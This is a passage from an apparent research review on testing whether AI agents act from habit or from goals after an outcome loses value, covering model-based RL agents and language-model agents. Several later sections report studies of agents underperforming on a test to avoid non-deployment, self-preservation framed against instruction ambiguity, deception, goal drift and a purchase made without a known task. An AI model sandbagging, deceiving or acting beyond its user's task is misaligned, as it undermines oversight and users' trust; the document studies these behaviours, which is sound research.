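Wan and colleagues tested three planners on a version of the field in which a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a model, stored a value for every square, and used the model to update one stored value per step. The "roving" planner updated a randomly chosen square, and the "local" planner updated the square it was on. The "two-step" planner also updated random squares, but its model predicted where it would be two steps later.

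All three learned the first task about equally well. Over 50,000 steps in the second phase, only the roving planner switched to the berry.

Sarsa, the model-free learner, also failed, but it earned more than the local and two-step planners. It kept walking to the apple and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while the two planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Ranking the agents by return would therefore have placed an agent with no model above two that had one. The experimenter should also record which goal each agent reaches, if any.

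### Values that change only where the agent is

The local planner fails because news about the apple never reaches the stored values outside the zone. Suppose the squares between the apple and the berry form a single row, numbered by their distance from the apple, and the zone consists of squares 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stored values after the first phase are

4.00, 3.60, 3.24, 2.92, 2.62, …

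In the second phase, the first two values fall to 1.00 and 0.90. The others stay as they were, because the agent never visits those squares. During a test, the agent looks one step ahead from square 3 and compares

towards the apple: 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81

towards the berry: 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.63

It steps towards the berry, to square 4, and compares again:

towards the apple: 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92

towards the berry: 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.36

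It returns to square 3 and shuttles between the two squares until the episode ends. The roving planner avoids this because it also updates the values of squares it is not visiting.

Wan and colleagues believe that a similar problem partly explains the results of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by searching with a learned model. MuZero stores the value estimates from its searches alongside its experience, and later trains on them without recalculating them. Outside the zone, its training targets therefore still reflect an apple worth 4.

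van Seijen and colleagues had tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. One goal was at the top of the hill and the other was to come almost to rest in the valley. MuZero's lowest regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, so it benefited from its model but fell short of an ideal planner. Letting it search five steps ahead instead of three did not help it adapt.

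### Predictions tied to the old policy

The two-step planner's model takes only the agent's first action as input, so its prediction depends on what the agent usually does next. By the end of the first phase, the agent nearly always heads for the apple. If it steps from square 5 towards the berry, its next step normally takes it back. The model therefore learns that a step towards the berry leads back to square 5, and planning with it rarely finds a route to the berry.

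van Seijen and colleagues measured how much agents gained from the first two phases, relative to Q-learning, another model-free method. The gain was 14.81 times as large with a one-step model, but only 0.94 times as large with a two-step model and 0.57 times with a five-step model. Models of this kind can thus leave an agent less able to use the news about the apple than an agent with no model at all.

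A successor representation passed the devaluation test at the fork, but it could fail in an open field because its predictions also depend on the agent's usual behavior.

A model that takes every action as an input can have a milder form of this problem, because it has seen little of what the old policy avoided. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the less accurately its model predicted the reward from that sequence. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide its search towards promising actions. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks.

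After devaluation, the best action is often one that the agent previously had good reason to avoid. Guidance from the old policy keeps the search where the model is accurate, but it also steers the search away from the berry.

### Stale experience and forgetting

Two further failures affect agents whose models are neural networks. Wan and colleagues studied PlaNet, which uses a learned model to search for good actions, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy on experience that its learned model generates. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm from camera images and earned reward for holding the arm's tip on either of two targets. As on the field, the reward for one target fell from 4 to 1 and the reward for the other stayed at 2.

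Both agents train their models on a large store of past experience, called a replay buffer. Replay helped some agents pass the test at the fork, but here it could have kept these two from adapting, because the buffer still contained many visits to the first target from when it was worth 4. So Wan and colleagues also tested versions whose buffers they emptied at each change of phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent adapted, with or without this change.

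To find out why the agents behaved similarly badly with the old buffer and with the emptied one, Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that each agent's model predicted at every position of the arm. With the old buffer, the model still overestimated the reward at the devalued target. With the emptied buffer, it predicted that reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong. The network had trained only on experience from inside the zone and lost what it had learned about other areas, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

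Simple arithmetic shows how stale experience can keep the agent going to the apple. A network trained on conflicting rewards for the same situation tends to predict their average. If a share p of the apple visits in the buffer date from before the change, the predicted reward is

4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

With an even mix of old and new visits, the predicted reward for the apple is 2.5. It falls below the berry's 2 only when the buffer holds more than twice as many new apple visits as old ones. Until then, an agent at equal distance from both goals plans correctly, given its prediction, when it chooses the apple. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later studied the same arm task in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. They found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 for the devalued target. With a small buffer it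 predicted about 1, but it had forgotten the reward at the other target.

The result of a devaluation test can depend on when the agent is tested. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trained a neural version of Dyna, an architecture that learns from remembered or simulated experience, on an 8-by-8 grid. With the two largest buffers, the agent came close to the best possible return early in the second phase and then got worse. An experimenter would have found a devaluation effect early in that phase but might have found none later.

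They attribute the decline to the buffer discarding old experience. Discarding cannot fully explain the decline, because one of the two buffers was large enough to keep everything. Experience from inside the zone made up a growing share of that buffer, and training may have given too little weight to the rest.

### Reading out the predicted reward

These failures suggest that, before calling an agent habitual, the experimenter should check whether its own prediction of the reward has changed, and where. This control corresponds to checking that a rat refuses the devalued pellets. The experimenter feeds the model observations from the apple, the berry and the area between them, and compares its predictions before and after the second phase.

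Suppose an agent fails to switch to the berry. Its predictions narrow down the reason.

| Predicted reward for the apple | Predicted reward for the berry | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | The model has not registered the change |
| 2.5 | 2 | Old experience still inflates the apple's predicted reward |
| 1 | 0 | The model has forgotten the berry |
| 1 | 2 | The fault lies in planning, stored values or the policy |

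Habit is a serious explanation only in the last row. In the first two rows, the agent's choice of the apple fits its own predictions, and in the third, it has no reason to look for the berry. Tests of unrelated abilities can also show whether retraining has damaged the agent's skills in general.

For an agent in the last row, the experimenter can check the later steps between prediction and action. If the stored values outside the zone are still based on an apple worth 4, the agent has the local planner's problem. If the model predicts that a step towards the berry leads back, it has the two-step planner's problem. The control for replay is also useful here. If a copy with extra time to plan chooses the berry, the original had not finished planning.

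The same check helps with the safety question about keys and chests. Suppose an agent keeps collecting keys after an experimenter has made the chests worthless. If the agent's model still predicts a reward for opening chests, the agent may be collecting keys only to get that reward, and the test has not shown that it values keys for their own sake.

An agent's model can make a correct prediction without the agent acting on it. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 train a policy network inside the model, and this network chooses actions during a test without comparing possible futures. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence, keeping all past experience, in three separate runs. On one early task, the model distinguished success from other moments about as well at the end of training as when it had first learned the task (ratios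 of 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01). Yet the agent's average scores on that task had dropped to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. DreamerV3's usual training method failed in all three runs, even after 20,000 updates. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts succeeded in all three, within 7,500 updates. The experiment changed no rewards and used small tasks and few runs, but it suggests that an agent can make the right predictions and still fail to act on them after a great deal of extra planning. Experimenters should therefore try more than one way of training the policy from the model before concluding that the predictions cannot influence the policy.

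Such an agent's behaviour can reasonably be called habitual at the moment of the test, because its policy network responds to the situation regardless of what the model now predicts. The agent may still be able to adjust its policy to a new reward, and it might pass if tested just after it finishes updating.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, likewise recommend testing predictions directly. They point out that an agent may act wrongly because it fails to retrieve information, predict consequences, compare them or organise a plan, and that performance reflects all of these together. An experimenter can check what the model predicts would follow from an action the agent didn't take, and what reward it predicts at a given place.

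### Repairing the planners

The strongest evidence that these failures need not be habits is that some agents adapted after researchers changed their memory. Wan and colleagues first succeeded with a version of Dyna that used a linear model instead of a neural network. Each observation activated only a few of the model's inputs, so learning about one part of the environment barely disturbed predictions elsewhere. The original linear Dyna failed when it planned from artificial inputs that matched no real situation. After Wan and colleagues made it plan from situations it had visited, it came close to the best possible return in Mountain Car. A neural version still failed, even with its best settings.

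Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed the neural agents by changing which experiences they discard. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest experience when it is full, whereas theirs drops the oldest experience in the neighbourhood of the new one, once that neighbourhood contains enough experiences. New visits to the apple gradually replace old ones in the buffer, while experiences of the berry remain. To judge which situations are neighbours, the agent uses a separate network, trained early on to place two situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

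With this buffer, neural Dyna, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all adapted. DreamerV2's predicted reward for the devalued target fell to about 1, and it still predicted the reward at the other target. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. Better memory management would not have been enough to make the original agents adapt if they had failed because they could not plan.

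Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the repair has limits. They changed only rewards and used environments that are easy to explore. Reaching a target with the arm took only about 25 actions. If the routes changed, the agent would also have to relearn which situations are neighbours.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the agent's model into parts. The agent groups situations by reward and keeps either a separate model for each group or one shared model with a separate reward predictor for each. When it meets an unexpected reward, it clears the old experience for the affected group and retrains only that group's model or reward predictor. In their experiments, the agents consistently formed three groups, one for each of the two goals and one for everything else.

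Agents with divided models adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer, including in harder versions with noisy rewards and a slippery zone. Keeping fully separate models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary model, but the shared version added almost nothing to either. However, the method suits this test unusually well, because the rewards divide the environment neatly and the agent has a built-in detector for exactly the kind of change the experimenters make. Passing is therefore weaker evidence that the agent would cope with other kinds of revaluation.

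### Newer world-model agents

Research on newer agents has focused on retaining old knowledge and recovering from physical changes. In an October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues discuss several recent methods that help a model retain what it learned on earlier tasks. They conclude that the published results do not show whether these agents can update what has changed while keeping what still holds, both of which a devaluation test requires.

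DreamerV3 can still perform poorly because of stale experience. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained it to make a simulated figure walk and then abruptly doubled gravity. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, an agent that continued training with its full buffer averaged a return of 256, while one that kept only its most recent 10,000 experiences averaged 459. Halving the strength of the motors gave a similar result, with returns of 173 and 467.

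Discarding old experience can also hurt performance. When Yang increased gravity by only 50%, the agent with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded experience levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid after the smaller change. Emptying an agent's buffer to help it register a devaluation may therefore make it worse at the task, so experimenters who do this should also run a sham copy with its buffer emptied in the same way.

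Other agents update their models while they act. *AdaJEPA* (2026) reports that a single training step after each new observation restored much of an agent's planning performance when its surroundings looked or behaved differently. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car took about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in how it drove, and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real world. That study leaves reward changes to future work. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), the system practises on a family of environments that differ in reward as well as physics and body, then adjusts a model from a few seconds of experience in a new environment.

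Fast adjustment of this kind is closest to LoCA's third phase, in which the agent can gather experience wherever it acts. A devaluation test depends on the second phase, in which the agent encounters the worthless apple in one place and has to choose differently in another. An agent that adapts within seconds of acting in a changed environment could still go for the apple the first time it chooses.

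## Language-model agents: answers taken from text and actions taken from context

The planners in the previous section had to learn from experience that the apple had lost its value. A language model can read about the loss in its prompt, and its training text describes how people respond to such losses, in stories about workers who quit when the pay stops, textbook chapters on habit, and published reports of devaluation experiments. A model can therefore produce a devaluation effect by continuing the prompt in a way familiar from that text. The record of its recent actions can also mask an effect, because that record often suggests a next step, and the model may take it whatever the task now requires.

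### Effects that the training text predicts

Schulz and Scheuber call the first possibility the extrapolation explanation and illustrate it with a 2025 experiment on anxiety. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the twenty items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. The model scored low when it received the items alone and high when it first received a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell part of the way back. Anyone who knows the literature on anxiety would have predicted both changes. The scores therefore can't show whether anything like anxiety arose in the model or whether it gave the answers that usually follow such texts.

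A devaluation test that announces the change has the same problem. After a sentence such as "apples no longer earn points", the obvious continuation is to go right for the berry. But if the prompt mentions that the agent has gone left ten thousand times, a model trained on text about habits may continue with another left move. Schulz and Scheuber warn that this may allow models to predict persistence after long training.

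If an agent goes right whenever it reads that apples are worthless, each choice can fairly be described as based on consequences, wherever the agent learned to choose this way. But an experimenter usually runs the test to find out what training did, for example whether thousands of rewarded left moves produced a habit. If a model without this training would make the same choice after reading the same text, the choice is no evidence about the training.

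### Forecasts by other models

Schulz and Scheuber propose measuring how well the text predicts the result by asking other language models for a forecast. The experimenter shows them everything the agent will read and tells them what the test will record. At least two forecasters take part, from developers other than the agent's own, and one of them should if possible have finished training before the study appeared. A copy of the agent would be a poor forecaster. Its prediction could match simply because the same weights answered a differently worded question. Each forecaster predicts the result for a person who has read the input and for a language model that has read it, under several wordings. The experimenter decides in advance how close a forecast must come to the result, relative to the variation between repeated runs.

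Suppose the agent goes left in 90% of its moves before the announcement and in 20% afterwards, and the experimenter counts any forecast within 10 percentage points as a match. Three forecasters predict 12%, 18% and 25%. All three match, so the test cannot distinguish an agent with goal-directed control, which acts for the apple, from one that continues the text. If the agent instead still goes left in 60% of its moves, and does so again in repeated runs, the forecasts have missed and the persistence needs another explanation. Habit is one possibility, but forecasters can also miss because of their own training or the wording of the question.

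Schulz and Scheuber tried the procedure on the anxiety experiment. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for each separate text. In new runs of the experiment, all four models tested showed both the rise and the fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted, and it did so over repeated runs. This larger fall is a good place to start looking for a mechanism inside the model, but it is not evidence of anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber have not tried the procedure on any other published result, or measured how often it would lead someone to dismiss a real effect.

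### Told copies

Forecasters need text they can read, and there may be none if training has changed the agent's weights. For this case, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a told copy, which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. A told copy of the apple agent would be given a description of thousands of episodes in which it went left for apples, and then the same announcement and choice as the trained agent. If both behave alike, a description is enough to produce the result. If they differ, training did something that the description did not, but the experimenter can conclude this only after showing that the copy can use such a description in some other task.

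They cite an experiment with people that shows why this comparison is useful. Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face by giving them a shock after it, by letting them watch someone else receive the shock, or by telling them that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When the face appeared too briefly for conscious perception, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted, but the other two did.

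Suppose the trained apple agent's preference for the berry (S) is 0.50 after a sham announcement and 0.80 after the real one, while the told copy's is 0.50 and 0.75. The effects are 0.30 and 0.25, and with 100 choices in each of the four conditions, the difference of 0.05 is only about half its standard error. The test then gives no reason to think that training contributed to the effect. If the trained agent had shown no effect while the told copy still showed one of 0.25, training would be the likely source of the persistence. However, reading about training may not affect a model the way training does, so Schulz and Scheuber regard a told copy that lacks the change as weaker evidence than a missed forecast.

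For a machine devaluation test, they propose training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then testing whether each knows which response earns which outcome. If strong habits cause persistence, only the copy with long training should persist, and its knowledge should be intact. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should persist and both should know less about the outcomes. Because text may also lead an agent to show these patterns, they rely most on silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network.

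Experimenters can also give forecasters less information by lowering the apple's reward without saying so anywhere in the text.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. No study of a machine trained on text had ruled out the extrapolation explanation, because none had used a forecast or a told copy. This left 27 states untested against that explanation. It did not apply to another nine, because the agents had never trained on text or every condition received the same input. The other seven studies induced no state.

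In thirteen studies, the researchers' own data supported an explanation other than a process shared with people. In twelve of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the result.

Two language models from different developers coded the studies and agreed on this classification for 41 of the 43, but no human checked their work. The audit covers induced states in general, and it shows how rarely researchers have tested for extrapolation, not how often extrapolation was the cause.

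### Characters, answer formats and familiar tests

Training by reward can bring out a persona, a character the model knows from text. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which researchers rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect advice. Afterward, its written reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona from attempts to make models drop their safety rules. A model rewarded for fetching apples might similarly take on the role of a devoted apple picker and stay in character after apples lose their value.

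The trained agent may persist because rewards strengthened a character, such as a devoted apple picker. Testing an untrained copy that is told the training history cannot rule this out, because the description may not evoke the same character. The experimenter can instead tell an untrained copy to play a devoted apple picker, without giving it the training history. If this copy persists as much as the trained agent, the role alone can explain the persistence.

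The answer format can also create an apparent preference. If the berry always comes first, a model that tends to pick the first option will seem to prefer the berry. Listing each fruit first in half of the runs cancels this bias.

If a language model judges whether the agent was still trying to get apples, the choice of judge can change the result. In *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), different judges scored the same answers with different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

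The test itself may also have been in the model's training data. New names and scenarios make it harder for the model to reproduce a published answer, but changing the situation so that the standard answer is wrong is more informative. In the earlier example, a nut on the left path still made left the better choice, so a model that merely reproduced the usual devaluation result would switch to the right.

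### Actions that the context suggests

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how far context can guide an agent when its task is hidden. They sampled 400 situations from partly completed tasks in three text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and online purchases in WebShop. They replaced each task description with "xxxx" but kept the history of actions, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting. Five models gave ten responses to each situation.

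In some situations, the context suggested a concrete next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe can open the safe. In other situations, the agent still had to choose an object, destination or procedure. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without a task.

| Environment | All situations | Next step suggested | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
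| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

The first column includes some situations that fit neither group. The situations compared occurred naturally, so they may differ in more than whether the context suggested a step. The gap also varied between models. In ALFWorld, the much smaller Qwen3-8B acted in 99.5% of responses when the context suggested a step and in 95.4% when it did not.

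Acting without a task is not always a mistake, since looking into a safe could serve many purposes. Some actions were harder to justify. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash explicitly acknowledged that the task was missing in 920 of its 960 actions, and a language-model judge classified all 920 as depending on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus, whose history showed that it had selected grey curtains, noted that the user's goal was missing, inferred that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains.

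That inference has some basis, because past actions are evidence about the task. The "xxxx" test therefore shows that models act without a stated task, but it does not show that they would ignore one.

A simple calculation shows how much of a devaluation effect the history can hide. Suppose an agent with a long record of left moves repeats them in 70% of its choices and compares the fruits' worth in the other 30%. Its share of left moves is then

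fruits equally good: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

apple worthless: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70

The drop is only 0.15. Without the record, the same agent would go from 0.50 to 0, a drop of 0.50.

### Replacing the task

A further test by Liu and colleagues gives the model a complete new task and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. For each situation, they chose a task that made the next action in the original record unsuitable, and they replayed the environment to confirm that the agent could still complete the new task. If the record continued with selecting blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They measured how often the model took the recorded action anyway:

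persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action / all responses

This is close to a revaluation test, since the new task changes what an action is worth while the history stays the same.

Seven models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters repeated the unsuitable action in at most 10% of responses before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on recorded actions with complete task descriptions. After 800 updates, the rate of repetition had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% in Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% in Ministral-8B.

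Part of this rise could come from better formatting, because responses that the scoring program could not read counted as not repeating the action. But persistence also rose between updates 20 and 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations, after the models had had some practice with the format. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model they tried it on, whose persistence in WebShop rose from 10.0% to 34.8%.

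They suggest that fine-tuning gives a model two ways to predict the same action. It can predict a purchase by checking the product against the task, or by noticing that the usual selections are complete. Both methods work on the training records, where task and context agree, so training performance cannot show which one the model uses. During fine-tuning, the models' attention to the task description fell and their attention to the current observation rose, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

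Liu and colleagues found that a model could state its task correctly and still not follow it. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action, yet persistence still rose from update 20 to update 800 in all three environments. In one case, the model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original record. Asking a language model what apples are now worth is therefore a weak test of whether the news will affect its choices.

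They reduced persistence by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. Their method compares how well the model predicts a recorded response when given the original task and when given a similar one, and penalises the model if the difference shrinks. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task was 47.6% with this method, compared with 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Experimenters training an agent for a devaluation test can similarly pair the same situations with different tasks, so that context alone does not determine the right action.

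### Subgoal, pattern or misunderstanding

Suppose a language-model agent has collected keys for thirty steps to open chests. The experimenter announces that the chests are now empty and asks for coins instead, but the agent goes on collecting keys. It may have come to value keys, be continuing the pattern in its history, or have misunderstood the new instruction. Gupta and colleagues list similar explanations, along with role-play and a learned tendency to finish the task. They criticise research on misaligned models for often lacking the controls needed to distinguish these explanations.

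Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs that agents adopt a temporary goal as a permanent one. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio, first to make a profit as a step towards reducing emissions, and then to reduce emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched goals almost perfectly, but the other three models, all now old, stuck with profit more the longer the first phase lasted.

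To find out why, they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. The agents then drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another version, they replaced the agents' earlier messages with random strings. The more random strings the history contained, the worse the agents pursued their goal. This suggests that models can copy a pattern that serves no goal. It is weaker evidence that copying caused the original drift, because most of the correlations between the two results were not significant.

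Newer models resist direct pressure better but can still continue another agent's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), several models took over the portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although both had kept to the goal when they managed the portfolio from the start. They had never pursued the wrong goal before, so reading GPT-4o-mini's record was enough to make them drift. The effect was much weaker when the models had to decide the order of patients in a simulated emergency room.

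Menon and colleagues also tested models on a record in which low emissions had been the temporary goal and profit was the final one. Most models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they already held. Attachment to low emissions seems an unlikely explanation, because it would have given the models a reason to keep buying those shares.

Other research also suggests that conversation history influences what models do. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stick to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it is poor as when it is good. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) periodically cut the history from twelve rounds to the latest one. Qwen3-8B's average score across eight environments was 68.9 with this method and 54.4 with the full history. Adding a summary of the deleted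 rounds gave almost the same score, 68.8, so the benefit came mainly from removing the history.

Unclear instructions can also cause persistence. Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that required agents to use their whole budget, including shares they already held, with one that omitted this requirement. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only with the explicit prompt, while most other models changed little. The absence of questions does not show that an agent understood its instructions. When Liu and colleagues gave agents incomplete or contradictory tasks and allowed questions, the agents asked none in 82% of 2,250 episodes.

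Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, propose clarifying the priorities to see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, ambiguity probably caused it. They applied this to an arithmetic test whose documentation stated that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which could suggest that it was trying to secure its deployment. However, its reasoning often treated the test's stated purpose, to find out whether it could be deployed, as a request for a low score. Two clearer versions of the test reduced the rate of low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the model's ordinary error rate. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly reports that models stopped putting an unfinished task ahead of a conflicting instruction once the prompt specified which took priority.

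The clearer versions of the arithmetic test may have changed other things besides clarity. One marked the passage about deployment as something to ignore, which could also have weakened a real motive to be deployed. *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to test explanations, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. It also attributes one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the experimenters had constructed.

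For the agent that keeps collecting keys, the experimenter can make three changes, each to a separate copy:

| Cause | Clear the history | Explain that keys earn nothing and open nothing useful | Allow access to keys only through a new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the agent value keys | Continues | Continues | Takes the new action |
| The history suggests collecting keys | Stops | Usually continues | Repeats the old action |
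| The instruction is unclear | Continues | Stops | Takes the new action |

Clearing the history must not remove facts that the agent needs, such as its position and the keys it holds. The current observation can still suggest an action, so the experimenter should include situations with no key in view. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that irrelevant objects resembling goals influenced an agent in a grid world. Clearing the history would also remove any attachment to keys that arose from it, so this control can detect only an attachment that training stored in the weights.

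The explanation should not forbid collecting keys, because an agent that values them might still obey a ban. Before the test, the experimenter has to confirm that the agent can use the new action to get keys when a task clearly calls for them. Otherwise, an agent that values keys but cannot work out how to get them would look as if it were just repeating its history.

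## Evidence that does not rest on the devaluation effect alone

Habit is one possible reason why an agent keeps going left for a worthless apple, and it is the one experimenters usually infer. But the test shows only that the devalued agent and its control behaved alike, which confusion, missing knowledge or too few runs could also explain. Better evidence for habit would show that a particular cue triggers the action, that the agent knows what the action earns but doesn't use this knowledge, or that disabling part of the network makes the agent sensitive to the outcome's value again.

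### Why a null result is weak evidence for habit

In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues criticise the assumption that behaviour must be habitual if it is not goal-directed. An animal may instead be confused, may not have learned the associations yet, or may try out different responses once it notices that rewards have stopped.

They also point out that animal experiments are often too small to detect a real effect. Experiments on artificial agents can be too small as well. Suppose devaluation raises an agent's preference for the berry (S) from 0.50 to 0.60. With 25 choices from the devalued copy and 25 from a sham copy, the experimenter would miss this effect about nine times out of ten. With 1,000 choices from each copy, an observed difference of 0.01 would rule out a true effect much larger than 0.05. That result would still not show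 whether the agent acts from habit, is confused or never learned which action earns the apple.

A group average can hide habits as well. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which the group showed a significant devaluation effect, even though only about a third of the participants responded more for the food that was still valuable. The rest responded about equally for both foods. Networks trained from different random starting weights may also differ from one another, so the experimenter should report the result for each one.

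### Actions that follow a cue

If a cue triggers a habit, changing the cue should change the action. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine tested this with 20 rats that always had two levers available. One cue was a steady light with background noise, and the other was a flashing light with a clicker. Only one lever earned sugar pellets during each two-minute cue, and pressing either lever between cues earned nothing.

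In the earlier extinction test, an aversion to the pellets did not reduce these rats' pressing. Rats with and without the aversion all pressed the lever that matched the current cue far more than the other lever. Rats that were confused or pressed at random would have used the two levers about equally, so this preference is better evidence for habit than the null result alone.

However, following a cue does not prove that an action is habitual. In a 1990 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, each of two responses earned one food under one cue and a different food under another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats used the cue to choose the response that would earn the other food. Turner and Balleine therefore look for both insensitivity to devaluation and a response specific to its cue. They used the same pellets for both levers because rats trained on two responses for different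 outcomes have tended to remain goal-directed.

In a second experiment, with 23 rats, Turner and Balleine made one cue less reliable by making pellets available in only half of its presentations during the last three training sessions. In the extinction test, rats with the aversion pressed the matching lever less than the other rats under the unreliable cue (p = 0.010), but devaluation had no significant effect under the reliable one. This null result is more convincing because the aversion did affect the same rats' pressing under the unreliable cue. But they analysed each cue separately, so the evidence that the effect of devaluation differed between the cues is weaker than it may appear.

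They also acknowledge that the aversion may have changed the wrong feature of the outcome. The rats learned to dislike the pellets' taste, but they may have been pressing because pellets relieve hunger. Similarly, if apples give an artificial agent both points and energy, it could keep collecting them for the energy after the experimenter has removed the points. It would look habitual even though it was acting for something it still valued.

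### Swapping cues for an artificial agent

An experimenter can adapt this design by training an agent with two lights. Under a blue light, going left earns an apple and going right earns nothing. Under a red light, going right earns the apple. The experimenter then devalues the apple, hides all outcomes, and swaps the lights without changing anything else in the scene. The agent trained with both lights, so the swap doesn't introduce an unfamiliar input.

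The table shows how often four agents might go left after the apple has lost its value.

| Agent | Left under blue | Left under red | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Goal-directed, has registered the loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chooses at random among three actions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Goal-directed, has not registered the loss | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The swap distinguishes a habitual agent from a random one, but not from a goal-directed agent that still expects a good apple. So the experimenter also needs to check that the agent refuses the apple when it is offered directly. An agent that stores a separate value for each action under each light would also behave like the one in the first row, so the swap can't distinguish such stored values from a direct link between cue and response.

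*EVOKE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, changes the goal but keeps the situation, the history and the available actions the same, much as Liu and colleagues did when they replaced the task. On a checkout page, for example, the agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. Changing the cue and the goal in separate tests gives clearer evidence of control by the cue. If the cue controls the action, the action should change when only the cue changes and stay the same when only the goal changes.

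### Testing what the agent knows about outcomes

To investigate whether persistence comes from strong habit or weak goal-directed control, an experimenter can separately test whether the agent has learned which action produces which outcome.

In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011), Gillan and other colleagues ran such a test with 21 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 30 healthy people. Participants saw a box with a fruit pictured on the front and learned which of two keys opened it. The box usually held a different fruit, and finding it earned points. A questionnaire then asked which key was correct for each box and which fruit was inside.

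In the final test, two of the six fruits inside the boxes now cost points. Each box appeared for one second, and participants had to press the correct key if the fruit inside was still valuable and hold back if it was not. Twenty people from each group took this test. The patients responded to 64% of the boxes with devalued fruits, compared with 40% for the healthy participants (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they responded to boxes with fruits that were still valuable.

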